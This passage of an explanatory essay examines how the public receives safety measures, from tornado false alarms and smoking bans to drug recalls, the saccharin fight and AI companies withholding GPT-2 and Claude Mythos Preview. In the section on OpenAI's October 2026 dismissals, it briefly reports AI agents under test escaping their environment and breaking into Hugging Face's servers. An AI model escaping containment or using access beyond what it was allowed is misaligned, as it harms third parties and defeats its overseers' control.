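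In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect is large, but the evidence is indirect because casualty figures do not measure how many people heard a warning and ignored it.

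Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to measuring this by asking people, within about a month of a warning, what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken shelter, but they did not seem to know that their ratios were high. About 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most areas had ratios above 50%. These ratings also did not predict whether people acted. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to estimate the ratio, or perhaps these counties differ in some other way. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

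Later surveys did not find the same pattern. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people there took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act. Both sets of surveys relied on people's own reports, and people probably overstate how often they act.

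An experiment at the University of Washington avoided some of these problems by controlling the warnings that participants saw. PreventionWeb reported that false alarms contributed to people ignoring weather warnings, but Lim and colleagues describe the result as showing that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both accounts could be right if only large differences in accuracy affect compliance.

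Research on other hazards is also divided. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no such effect, but *Behavioral Fatigue* mentions many reports of people who stopped evacuating after several needless evacuations and died as a result. On balance, false alarms probably do some harm, but people are more forgiving than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Many of Trainor's respondents thought a warning could be justified even if no tornado came.

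If forecasters issue fewer warnings to reduce false alarms, they will miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice had about equally large effects on casualties, so accepting shorter notice in return for fewer false alarms would not save lives. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings anyway, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. An authority may also lose more trust by missing a disaster than by raising a false alarm, as *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues about volcanoes.

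It is unclear how far any of this applies to something like the swine flu programme. For most people, a tornado warning means a short time in a shelter, and they may hear several in a year. A government that tries to vaccinate an entire country asks for much more, and people have few earlier attempts to compare it with.

### Waiting for visible harm

Six weeks after the swine flu programme stopped, a different strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only available vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine, and nobody knew which component, if either, had caused the paralysis. Califano released the combined vaccine for people at high risk. Schwartz approved, writing that the government now stood "where it should have stood all along". The outbreak gave people a visible reason for the decision. But Califano also offered the vaccine to far fewer people and let the press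 and public watch his advisers debate the decision, so timing was only one of the differences from the swine flu programme.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why visible harm matters so much. The problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists work on and the political mood develop largely independently. A "policy window" opens when a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood come together, often after a disaster or an election. It may close quickly, so advocates need to have a proposal ready.

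American drug law fits this account well. A 1933 bill to replace the weak food and drug law of 1906 stalled for years. In 1937 the Massengill company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the product for safety, and the law did not require it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

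Thalidomide created the next opportunity to tighten drug regulation. Companies sold it in dozens of countries as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and about 10,000 children were born with severe defects. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices, and his bill was in trouble. In July 1962 *The Washington Post* published Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had passed a law that required companies to prove that their drugs worked. That requirement didn't address the problem with thalidomide, which was that it was unsafe, but Kefauver already had a bill ready when the story appeared.

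Kelsey is also a rare example of someone who became famous for preventing harm. Americans could see what she had prevented because other countries had approved the drug. Ford had no such comparison in 1976, because swine flu did not spread in the countries that waited either.

Even a mistaken fear can create a chance to act. In the summer of 1976, insurers would not cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, and a bill to protect the companies from lawsuits had stalled in Congress. Then an unknown illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and for a few days it seemed to be a possible outbreak of swine flu. It was a new disease, now called Legionnaires' disease, but Congress passed the bill within a week. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the bill might otherwise never have passed.

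Cases like these make waiting look more effective than it is, because people remember the disasters that led to laws and forget those that did not. Waiting for a disaster to build support also means waiting until people have been hurt. A more defensible approach is to prepare a proposal in advance and argue for it by pointing to harm that has already happened, including smaller accidents or disasters in other countries. This approach does not help against a danger whose first visible harm would be irreversible.

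### Whether early unpopularity lasts

Some measures gain support once people have lived with them. Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004. The psychologist Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed Irish smokers before and after the ban. Support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. They also surveyed smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet, to check whether the change was part of a wider trend.

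Other countries had similar results. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* reports that support for smoke-free workplaces among French smokers rose from 41.5% before the law to 54.3% afterwards and 68.5% in a later survey. Support also rose among non-smokers, from 52.9% to 73.4%, so some of the change may reflect a general shift in opinion. *Lessons from an Evaluation of a Provincial-Level Smoking Control Policy in Shanghai* reports that support for a total workplace ban there rose from 75.8% to 87.3%. It rose most among hotel staff, whose workplaces had previously had almost no restrictions, and did not change significantly among hospital staff, whose workplaces already had them. One would expect this pattern if people were responding to the experience of cleaner air.

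The people these laws were mainly meant to protect did not always oppose them at first. Hilton, Semple and colleagues (2007), in *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*, found that 69% of Scottish bar workers agreed with the proposed law, although 49% thought it would damage business.

Stockholm took a different approach, testing its congestion charge before holding a vote on it. The charge was aimed at traffic and pollution more than safety. From January to July 2006 the city charged drivers who crossed into or out of the centre on weekdays. Before the trial only about a third of residents supported the idea. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial and rose again when it ended. In September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. Within about five years, roughly two-thirds of residents supported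 it. However, many of the people who drove into the city lived in neighbouring municipalities, and most of the municipalities that held their own votes rejected the charge.

Voters in Edinburgh in 2005 and Greater Manchester in 2008 rejected congestion charges by margins of about three to one or higher, but neither place had tried one. They might have come to like the charges, as people in Stockholm did, or the schemes might have been worse than Stockholm's. Surveys taken five years after a measure begins omit those that never started or that opponents quickly repealed, so they probably exaggerate how often people come to support measures they first opposed.

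People had time to judge the Irish ban and the Stockholm trial partly because opponents had no quick way to stop either one. Ireland's law covered every pub at once, so no landlord could win customers from a neighbour by allowing smoking. In Stockholm, opponents knew when the trial would end and that they would then get a vote, which made it easier to tolerate. By contrast, OpenAI's staff got Altman's dismissal reversed in five days, too soon for anyone to find out how the company would do without him.

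These measures also had benefits that people could notice. Smokers could smell the difference in pubs, and drivers could see that the roads were emptier. A precaution against a rare disaster usually has no noticeable benefit, however long it lasts. Five more years of swine flu vaccination would have caused more cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, with no benefit that anyone could see.

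## Explaining the decision

A precaution against a rare danger usually has no visible benefit, so people have to judge it largely by the explanation they get. That explanation has to persuade them that the danger is real and that the people in charge had the right to make the decision.

Most research on how much an explanation helps comes from workplaces, where employers regularly have to announce pay cuts, redundancies and refusals.

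### A pay cut at two factories

The best-known study is Greenberg (1990), *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*. After losing two large contracts, an American manufacturer cut everyone's pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying people off. It gave a full explanation at one of the two plants, chosen at random.

At that plant the company's president held a meeting of about 90 minutes. The president showed charts of the firm's cash flow, said the cut applied to everybody including the president, apologised repeatedly and spent about an hour answering questions. At the other plant a vice-president held a 15-minute meeting, blamed the cut on the lost contracts and promised the same ten-week limit, but gave no figures or apology and offered to take only one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. A third plant, where pay did not change, served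 as a comparison.

Greenberg estimated theft from the share of tools, supplies and other stock that the company could not account for. Losses at the three plants were similar before the pay cut and after it ended, but differed during it.

| Plant | Stock unaccounted for during the pay cut | Resignations during the pay cut |
|---|---|---|
| Pay cut, short explanation | 8.9% | 12 of 52 workers |
| Pay cut, full explanation | 5.7% | 1 of 63 |
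| No pay cut | 3.7% | 0 of 65 |

If the third plant shows what losses would have been without a pay cut, the full explanation prevented about three-fifths of the extra theft. In questionnaires, workers who heard it rated their pay no less fair than before, though they were earning 15% less.

The vice-president had given the real cause of the pay cut, so a brief, accurate reason was evidently not enough to keep theft down. But Greenberg had no plant where management cut pay without explaining why, so the study can't show whether the short explanation was better than none.

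Each explanation was given at only one plant, so differences between the plants may also have contributed to the result. If one workforce was already more inclined to steal when its pay fell, it had an even chance of getting the short speech. Greenberg acknowledges this possibility, and also that the two speeches differed in so many ways that nobody can tell whether the charts, the apologies or the president's rank made the difference.

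### Lawsuits, excuses and justifications

For *The winding road from employee to complainant*, Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000) interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. Claims for wrongful termination correlated most strongly with how people felt their employer had treated them when it let them go and with how much money they expected to win.

People who have decided to sue may remember their treatment as worse than it was. The researchers checked for this by interviewing 163 of them again four months later, and concluded that the feelings had led to the claims. Employers who break the law may also tend to behave badly in the final meeting, and the second interview addresses this possibility less well than it addresses faulty memory. Treatment at dismissal also includes much more than the reasons given, such as whether a guard walks the person to the door.

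*To justify or excuse?* (Shaw, Wild and Colquitt, 2003) provides the broadest evidence, combining results from 54 independent samples. Explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they behaved afterwards, and the benefits were larger when the news was bad. PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press summary, reports that an adequate explanation made employees about 43% less likely to retaliate. "Retaliation" in this research includes anger and complaints as well as theft, so the figure does not mean that 43% fewer people would join a revolt.

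Shaw and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation. In an excuse, decision-makers admit that the result is bad but deny responsibility for it, perhaps because circumstances left them no choice. In a justification, they accept responsibility but argue that the decision was right or less harmful than it looks. Excuses worked better because a believable excuse shows that nothing else was feasible, whereas a justification prompts people to argue about whether the goal was worth the harm.

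This is awkward for anyone planning a safety-motivated intervention, because intervening is usually a choice. A regulator can honestly use an excuse if the law requires it to withdraw any drug above a certain level of risk, but a board that dismisses a chief executive has to rely on the less effective kind of explanation.

An explanation that gives no reasons may be worse than no explanation. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, describe an experiment in which people received bad news with a polite message, an apology or no message. Neither the polite message nor the apology gave reasons for the decision. People who received either one thought the decision was less fair, and were more likely to suspect manipulation, than people who received no message.

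Explanations also depend on existing trust, and it may be too late to earn that trust once a decision has to be explained. Bobocel and Zdaniuk also describe a survey at a hospital that was giving its nurses more authority. Nurses were more likely to believe management's reasons if they already trusted management and if their colleagues believed the reasons.

None of these studies concerned a safety decision. Greenberg's workers had no obvious reason to doubt that the contracts were gone or that the president could set their pay, and they knew the cut would end in ten weeks. In a safety dispute, people may doubt both the danger and the decision-maker's right to act, and their losses may be permanent. The studies also measured fairness, theft and lawsuits rather than support. Workers who stole less might still have voted to reverse the cut, and the 28 experiments by Esaiasson and colleagues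 suggest they would have. This research also can't show whether a decision was right, since a skilful explanation of a foolish decision would presumably work too, at least until people found out.

### What to put in an explanation

An explanation needs to start with specific facts, because without them people can only take the decision-maker's word. OpenAI's directors wrote that Altman was "not consistently candid", which gave employees the directors' opinion of him but no account of what he had done. A useful explanation includes dates and numbers and separates firsthand observations from secondhand reports.

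The board then needs to connect the facts to its mandate. People may not see why a board set up to protect the public should care that a chief executive misreported a lawyer's opinion. The connection is clearer if the board explains that it relied on the chief executive to tell it whether new models had passed their safety reviews.

Describing the alternatives also helps. If the decision-maker tried a warning first and it failed, or considered a narrower restriction and found that it would not work, the explanation works partly as an excuse while still acknowledging that someone made a choice. The president in Greenberg's study did this by telling workers that the pay cut would prevent layoffs.

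People will then want to know who is in charge, what they should do on Monday and when they will hear more. Decision-makers who have worked on a problem for weeks easily forget to explain this because the answers seem obvious to them.

Finally, the decision-maker should say what would reverse the decision. Russell Alexander asked this kind of question in the swine flu programme and never got an answer. An answer shows opponents what they would have to prove and makes it harder for the decision-maker to keep finding new reasons. The condition has to be one that the decision-maker would honour. Some decisions, such as the dismissal of a leader who has since taken another job, can't easily be undone, but an independent review could still clear the leader's name.

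The following example is invented. A hospital stops using a pump that gives patients measured doses of medicine, and it could announce this as follows:

> After a careful review, we have decided to withdraw the R4 infusion pump. Patient safety is our highest priority, and we thank staff for their understanding.

Or it could write:

> On Monday we will withdraw all 212 R4 infusion pumps. In March and April, nine of them gave patients at least twice the dose the nurse had set. Two patients needed intensive care, and both have recovered. Our engineers cannot reproduce the fault, so we cannot tell which pumps are safe. Hospital policy makes the medical director responsible for withdrawing equipment that has injured patients. She considered keeping the pumps for low-risk drugs, but staff move them between wards and could easily use one for a higher-risk drug by mistake. Replacements arrive on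 Sunday. They take longer to set up, so we will postpone some routine treatment for about two weeks. We will publish the engineers' report on 1 June. We will bring the R4 pumps back if the manufacturer finds the fault and repaired pumps run for 1,000 hours without an error.

The second version is easier to attack. A nurse could object that nine faulty pumps out of 212 is not many, or that postponing treatment will hurt more patients than the pumps did. The hospital might lose that argument, and perhaps it should. But the nurse would be arguing about the evidence, whereas the first version leaves staff to guess the reason, and some will guess that the hospital wanted to save money.

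Staff may also care who tells them about a decision. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that employees who kept their jobs after layoffs thought the process was fairer if they first heard the news from their own manager, especially if they already got on well with that manager. An organisation that wants this benefit has to brief its managers before it announces the decision.

Decision-makers are often tempted to say little, perhaps most of all when they are at fault. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe an experiment in which business students imagined having to lay people off. Those who imagined that their own mismanagement had caused the layoffs planned to spend less time explaining them than those who could blame outside conditions.

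### When some facts have to stay private

A board can have good reasons for leaving things out of its explanation. One is that a person it publicly accuses of lying may sue for defamation. The law varies, but in the United States truth is a defence, and many states give some protection to statements made in good faith to people who share an interest in the matter, such as colleagues. A board can therefore often tell its staff more than it tells the press. Describing events is also safer than judging character. "On 3 May he told us that the lawyers had approved the release, and the lawyers say they had not" is easier to prove than "he is a liar", and more informative.

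Lawyers may also warn that an explanation could waive privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and their clients out of court. A client who discloses some legal advice may have to hand over related advice. But privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a board can refuse to publish its lawyers' memo and still say what happened.

Confidential sources are harder to protect, because in a small organisation the details of an incident may reveal who reported it. The decision-maker can ask the source which details are safe to use, or look for documents and other witnesses that support the same facts. If the whole case rests on one person who cannot be named or questioned, the decision-maker has reason to doubt that the evidence is strong enough to act on.

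Occasionally the information itself is dangerous. Criminals could use a detailed account of an unrepaired software flaw or a method for making a virus more contagious.

These constraints rarely justify saying nothing. A written summary can leave out names and technical details. If people would not trust a summary, an outsider can read the full evidence and report whether it supports the decision. This works best if the sceptics help choose the outsider and the review starts early. At OpenAI, the outside review of Altman's dismissal began only after he had returned, too late to help the directors who had dismissed him.

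Another option is to promise to publish by a certain date. A hash function can make such a promise checkable. It turns a document into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and whoever makes the promise publishes only the string at first. Nobody can work back from the string to the document, but when the document appears, anyone can check that it produces the same string and so hasn't been altered. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with some of the software flaws found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, while the makers of the software were still fixing them.

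### Warnings that look like advertising

Even a detailed explanation may not persuade people who suspect the motive behind it. AI companies face an unusual form of this problem, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. It released only a small version and withheld the largest, saying people might use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse or to impersonate others. OpenAI called this an experiment, admitted it was not sure it had made the right decision, and promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months.

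Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing other scientists' attempts to reproduce it. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled a blog post "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". OpenAI had published sample texts and test scores, but few outsiders could try the model it was warning about, and nobody had yet misused it.

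As promised, OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 of computing. The last delay probably achieved very little anyway. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the different versions, and the largest scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version that was already public.

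OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself. It was a better forecast of what people would do with later models, which spammers and propagandists have used widely. OpenAI had also been open about its doubts. But critics who thought in 2019 that the company was exaggerating had little reason to change their minds when the model came out and nothing much happened.

People still remembered GPT-2 seven years later (InfoQ, 2026). On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to make it generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. InfoQ describes a Reddit thread in which users asked whether this was hype or marketing, and some brought up GPT-2. Another commenter suspected that the model might be extremely expensive to run and not good enough at other tasks, which would also be reasons not to release it. In *Anthropic's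 Mythos*, Trent asked whether the announcement was "carefully crafted hype".

Others took the warning seriously. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". Within days, CNBC reported that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an emergency meeting about the model.

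Anthropic offered more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it also published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling. More importantly, it let some outsiders use the model through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Build Fast with AI reports that roughly 50 organisations joined.

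The most useful confirmation came from one of the software makers, Mozilla. Its Firefox security team credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 previously unknown flaws, which the team addressed in a new version, Build Fast with AI reports. Programmers who have to repair flaws have no obvious reason to invent them. The number does not show how many of the flaws attackers could have used, or how soon they would have found them without the model, but it is much better evidence of danger than anyone had for GPT-2.

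None of this shows what Anthropic's motives were. The announcement brought the company a great deal of attention, and someone there probably expected that. But a warning can be good publicity and also be true, and people can find out whether it is true by checking the claim rather than the sincerity of those making it. A company that wants to be believed can make checking easier by giving access to people who would be glad to prove it wrong. It is much harder to find out whether the restriction prevented any attacks, for the same reason that nobody could tell which of the 100 precautions in the earlier example were needed.

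### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Three years after OpenAI's directors failed to explain why they had dismissed Altman, the company's managers faced similar complaints about the dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI did not present these dismissals as a safety measure, so they do not count as safety-motivated interventions, but they show that vague accusations cause trouble for managers as well as boards.

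In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Of the three researchers, Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

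According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. OpenAI did not say publicly what the violations were.

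The researchers gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in posts online. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in conversation, not in writing, that the reason for the decision was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was working out its policies for the investigation as it went along, and Korbak had tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

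Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and believed senior people supported the work. He thinks OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

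The three also denied leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press. They had heard a rumour about a memo to the board, but said nobody had raised it with them, so they had never had a chance to answer it.

The two accounts overlap more than the tone of the dispute suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the message, and Korbak agrees that he spoke to METR at length. The two sides dispute whether this broke a rule and whether the rule was clear at the time. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while Korbak and colleagues say that conduct that was normal a month earlier had suddenly become grounds for dismissal. Dated copies of the policies would help considerably to settle this disagreement.

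Neither account is complete. The researchers have their reputations to defend and may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI may be unable to describe the violations without revealing the information it wants to protect, and employers often say little about dismissals for fear of being sued. But OpenAI publicly said that three named people had broken its trust, a damaging accusation, and gave no facts that an outsider could check.

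The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up because they cannot tell what is allowed. This is plausible, but the researchers offer no survey or other direct evidence. Some politicians shared the concern. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

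The researchers addressed their letter to three bodies they described as overseeing safety at OpenAI. Those bodies could compare the evidence with the policies without publishing either. The remaining staff would take their verdict more seriously if someone outside the company whom both sides trusted read the evidence with them.

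## Recalls and bans of medicines, vaccines, sweeteners and car features

An authority that finds a danger in a product people already use can withdraw it, pause its use during an investigation, restrict who may have it, or warn people and let them decide. Manufacturers have the same options and often act before a regulator orders them to. A withdrawal protects the most people from the danger, but it also takes the product away from those for whom it was worth the risk, and some of them will want it back.

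### Two drugs that came back

In February 2000 the FDA approved alosetron, sold as Lotronex, for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Some patients soon developed severe constipation or ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply, and several died. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the manufacturer withdrew the drug that year after discussing its side effects with the FDA.

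Some women had found that alosetron let them work or travel normally again. They wrote to the FDA in large numbers, and some formed the Lotronex Action Group to campaign for the drug's return.

The figures partly support their case. *Pharmacotherapy for Irritable Bowel Syndrome* reports that for every four patients who take alosetron, one improves overall who would not have improved on a placebo. About 1 in 800 gets ischaemic colitis, so about 200 patients benefit for each case of colitis. Constipation is much more common, affecting around 25% of patients on standard doses, though *Irritable bowel syndrome* notes that a lower dose can control it.

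But the size of the benefit was in dispute. A published trial had graphed relative differences in pain and discomfort, which made the drug look effective. When the researcher Barbehenn plotted the absolute scores from the FDA's review, the two groups' results were almost the same. This does not necessarily contradict the later figures, because alosetron helps less with pain than with other symptoms, such as urgency.

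In June 2002 the FDA allowed alosetron back for women with severe symptoms whom other treatments had failed. They had to start on a lower dose and sign an agreement about the risks, and their doctors had to enrol in a special programme. The journalist Ray Moynihan asked in the *BMJ* that year whether this was "a case study in regulatory capture, or a victory for patients' rights". It is hard to tell, because patients and the manufacturer both pressed for the drug's return. *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies* reports that the programme ended in 2023, after studies found the drug safer than doctors had first thought.

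Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis. *Disease Modifying Strategies in Multiple Sclerosis* reports that in a trial of 942 patients, the drug cut relapses by 68% and the risk of lasting progression of disability by 42% over two years. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2004. Three patients in trials then developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in February 2005. *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis* counts two deaths among the three, while *Halo and spillover effect illustrations for selected beneficial medical devices and drugs* counts only one, perhaps because doctors did not recognise one of the cases as PML until later.

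Researchers then re-examined the trial patients and put the risk of PML at about 1 in 1,000 over a year and a half of treatment. When the FDA's advisers met in March 2006, patients asked them to bring natalizumab back despite that risk, and the advisers agreed unanimously. The drug returned in June with a prominent warning. Patients and doctors had to join a programme called TOUCH, which tells them about PML.

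Patients can now make a much better-informed choice about natalizumab than they could in 2006. *Immunological Aspects of Approved MS Therapeutics* puts the risk of PML below 0.1 in 1,000 for people without antibodies to the virus that causes it. The risk can reach 23 in 1,000 for people who have the antibodies, have taken other drugs that suppress the immune system, and have used natalizumab for more than two years. But *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* reports that some doctors do not test for the antibodies, and criticises the programme for not requiring them to report the result or tell the patient.

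In both cases the people asking for the drug were also the ones it might kill, which made it easier for the FDA to give way. The FDA might have avoided the alosetron campaign by agreeing on similar restrictions with the manufacturer in 2000. Stopping sales first was easier to defend with natalizumab, because in February 2005 nobody knew whether hundreds more cases would follow the first three.

### Two measures that Congress reversed

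In the early 1970s most American drivers did not wear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with air bags, but these were taking longer than planned. As a stopgap, it required new cars from August 1973 to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front-seat passengers had buckled up.

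The seat-belt interlock in 1974 cars raised belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a survey at 138 sites that found 59% of drivers of 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a buzzer and a light. NHTSA's survey in 19 cities put the figure for 1974 cars at 67%. The agency later estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saves about 250 lives a year. By that rough measure, even the 31-point increase in the first survey would have saved more than 7,000 lives a year once every car had an interlock, provided drivers left it connected.

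NHTSA issued its seat-belt interlock rule despite discouraging results from the only trial it had funded, which used rental cars. A third of the drivers in the trial said they would disconnect such a system in their own car, and the interlock did not produce significantly more belt use than a buzzer.

Many drivers complained to Congress. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw has said that members received more letters about the interlock than about the Saturday Night Massacre, when President Nixon forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate. In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 to abolish the requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. President Ford signed the final law that October. In his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), he called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual" and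 urged everybody to wear a seat belt.

The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, a file of advice to Ford, contains a letter in which the National Transportation Safety Board objected to the change but accepted the bill for its other safety measures. The Department of Transportation thought this was the best compromise it could get.

The backlash also weakened a milder alternative, the warning buzzer, which the new law limited to eight seconds. A later study of rental cars in Phoenix found that the short warning made no difference. With it, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% without it. When somebody petitioned NHTSA in 1998 to require better reminders, the agency replied that it still had no power to require a longer sound.

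State governments eventually succeeded where the interlock had failed. New York passed the first law requiring adults to wear seat belts in 1984, and by 1992 most states had one. The Transportation Research Board reports that observed belt use rose from 14% to 62% over those eight years. These laws also forced people to buckle up, so compulsion alone cannot explain the revolt of 1974. One difference may be that drivers could ignore the law for a short trip across a car park, while the interlock required a belt every time. The states also acted one by one after years of argument, and the car industry lobbied for the laws.

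Three years after the interlock's repeal, Congress intervened again, this time over saccharin. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban the sweetener because rats that ate large amounts of it had developed bladder cancer. The agency had banned cyclamate, another artificial sweetener, in 1969, so banning saccharin too would have left Americans with no calorie-free sweetener. People with diabetes, people trying to lose weight and the soft-drink industry objected strongly.

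The FDA expected saccharin to cause about 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year, or about 1 for every 180,000 Americans, according to Park (1977) in *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney*. But its officials also said that a person would need to drink 800 bottles of diet soda a day to match the dose given to rats, which made the ban sound absurd. They said they had no choice but to ban it, because the Delaney clause of the food and drug law prohibits any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals.

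This explanation didn't help, although it was a genuine excuse, the kind that did best in the research on how people take bad news. Telling people that the law required the ban suggested that the FDA might not think saccharin was dangerous, and it directed their anger at a law that Congress could change. Time reported that in some congressional offices, two out of every three letters and calls were about saccharin. One Senate aide said members dreaded voting on "how much cancer is to be allowed in food".

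In April the FDA offered a compromise under which shops could sell saccharin as tablets or powder but manufacturers could not put it in food or drink, according to American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine*. This would have let individuals choose whether to take the risk, but Congress did not think it went far enough. In November it passed the *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977), which barred the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months, ordered more research and required warning labels. Congress kept extending the 18-month period. The FDA gave up its proposal in 1991, and the warning labels disappeared after 2000. By then researchers had concluded that saccharin causes tumours in rats through a process that does not occur in people.

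The interlock would have saved thousands of lives, while the saccharin ban would probably have saved none. Congress undid both by large majorities and for much the same reason, so no one could have told from the public's reaction which measure was right.

### Pausing a vaccine

On 13 April 2021 American health agencies recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. Of about 6.8 million people who had received it, six women had developed rare blood clots with low platelet counts, and one had died. When the pause ended ten days later, the agencies knew of 15 cases and three deaths among about 8 million recipients, and they allowed vaccination to resume with a warning.

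*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* concludes that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination, although many people had feared it would frighten Americans away from all Covid vaccines. The study used two large internet surveys. About two-thirds of respondents had heard of the pause, and 44% of those could name blood clots as the reason without a prompt. Among unvaccinated people, the proportion who were hesitant rose before and during the pause and then levelled off.

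That conclusion needs some caution. As willing people get vaccinated, those who remain will be more hesitant on average, so the proportion would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. The pause also affected the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) tried to get around this by asking people how they would have felt without the pause, but people may not know. They also found gaps in people's understanding of the official message.

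The pause made some people less willing to get any Covid vaccine, not only Johnson & Johnson's, and the effect depended on how much they trusted the health authorities. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine never became popular again. By the spring of 2022, Americans had received about 18 million doses of it, only 10 million more than before the pause. But the company also had serious manufacturing problems, and by the summer of 2021 other vaccines were easy to get.

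Europe provides better evidence, because some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and others did not. By 10 March the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received 30 reports of blood clots among about 5 million recipients, no more than expected in the general population. Most European governments paused the vaccine within days. On 18 March the EMA said its benefits outweighed the risks, and most of those governments soon resumed using it.

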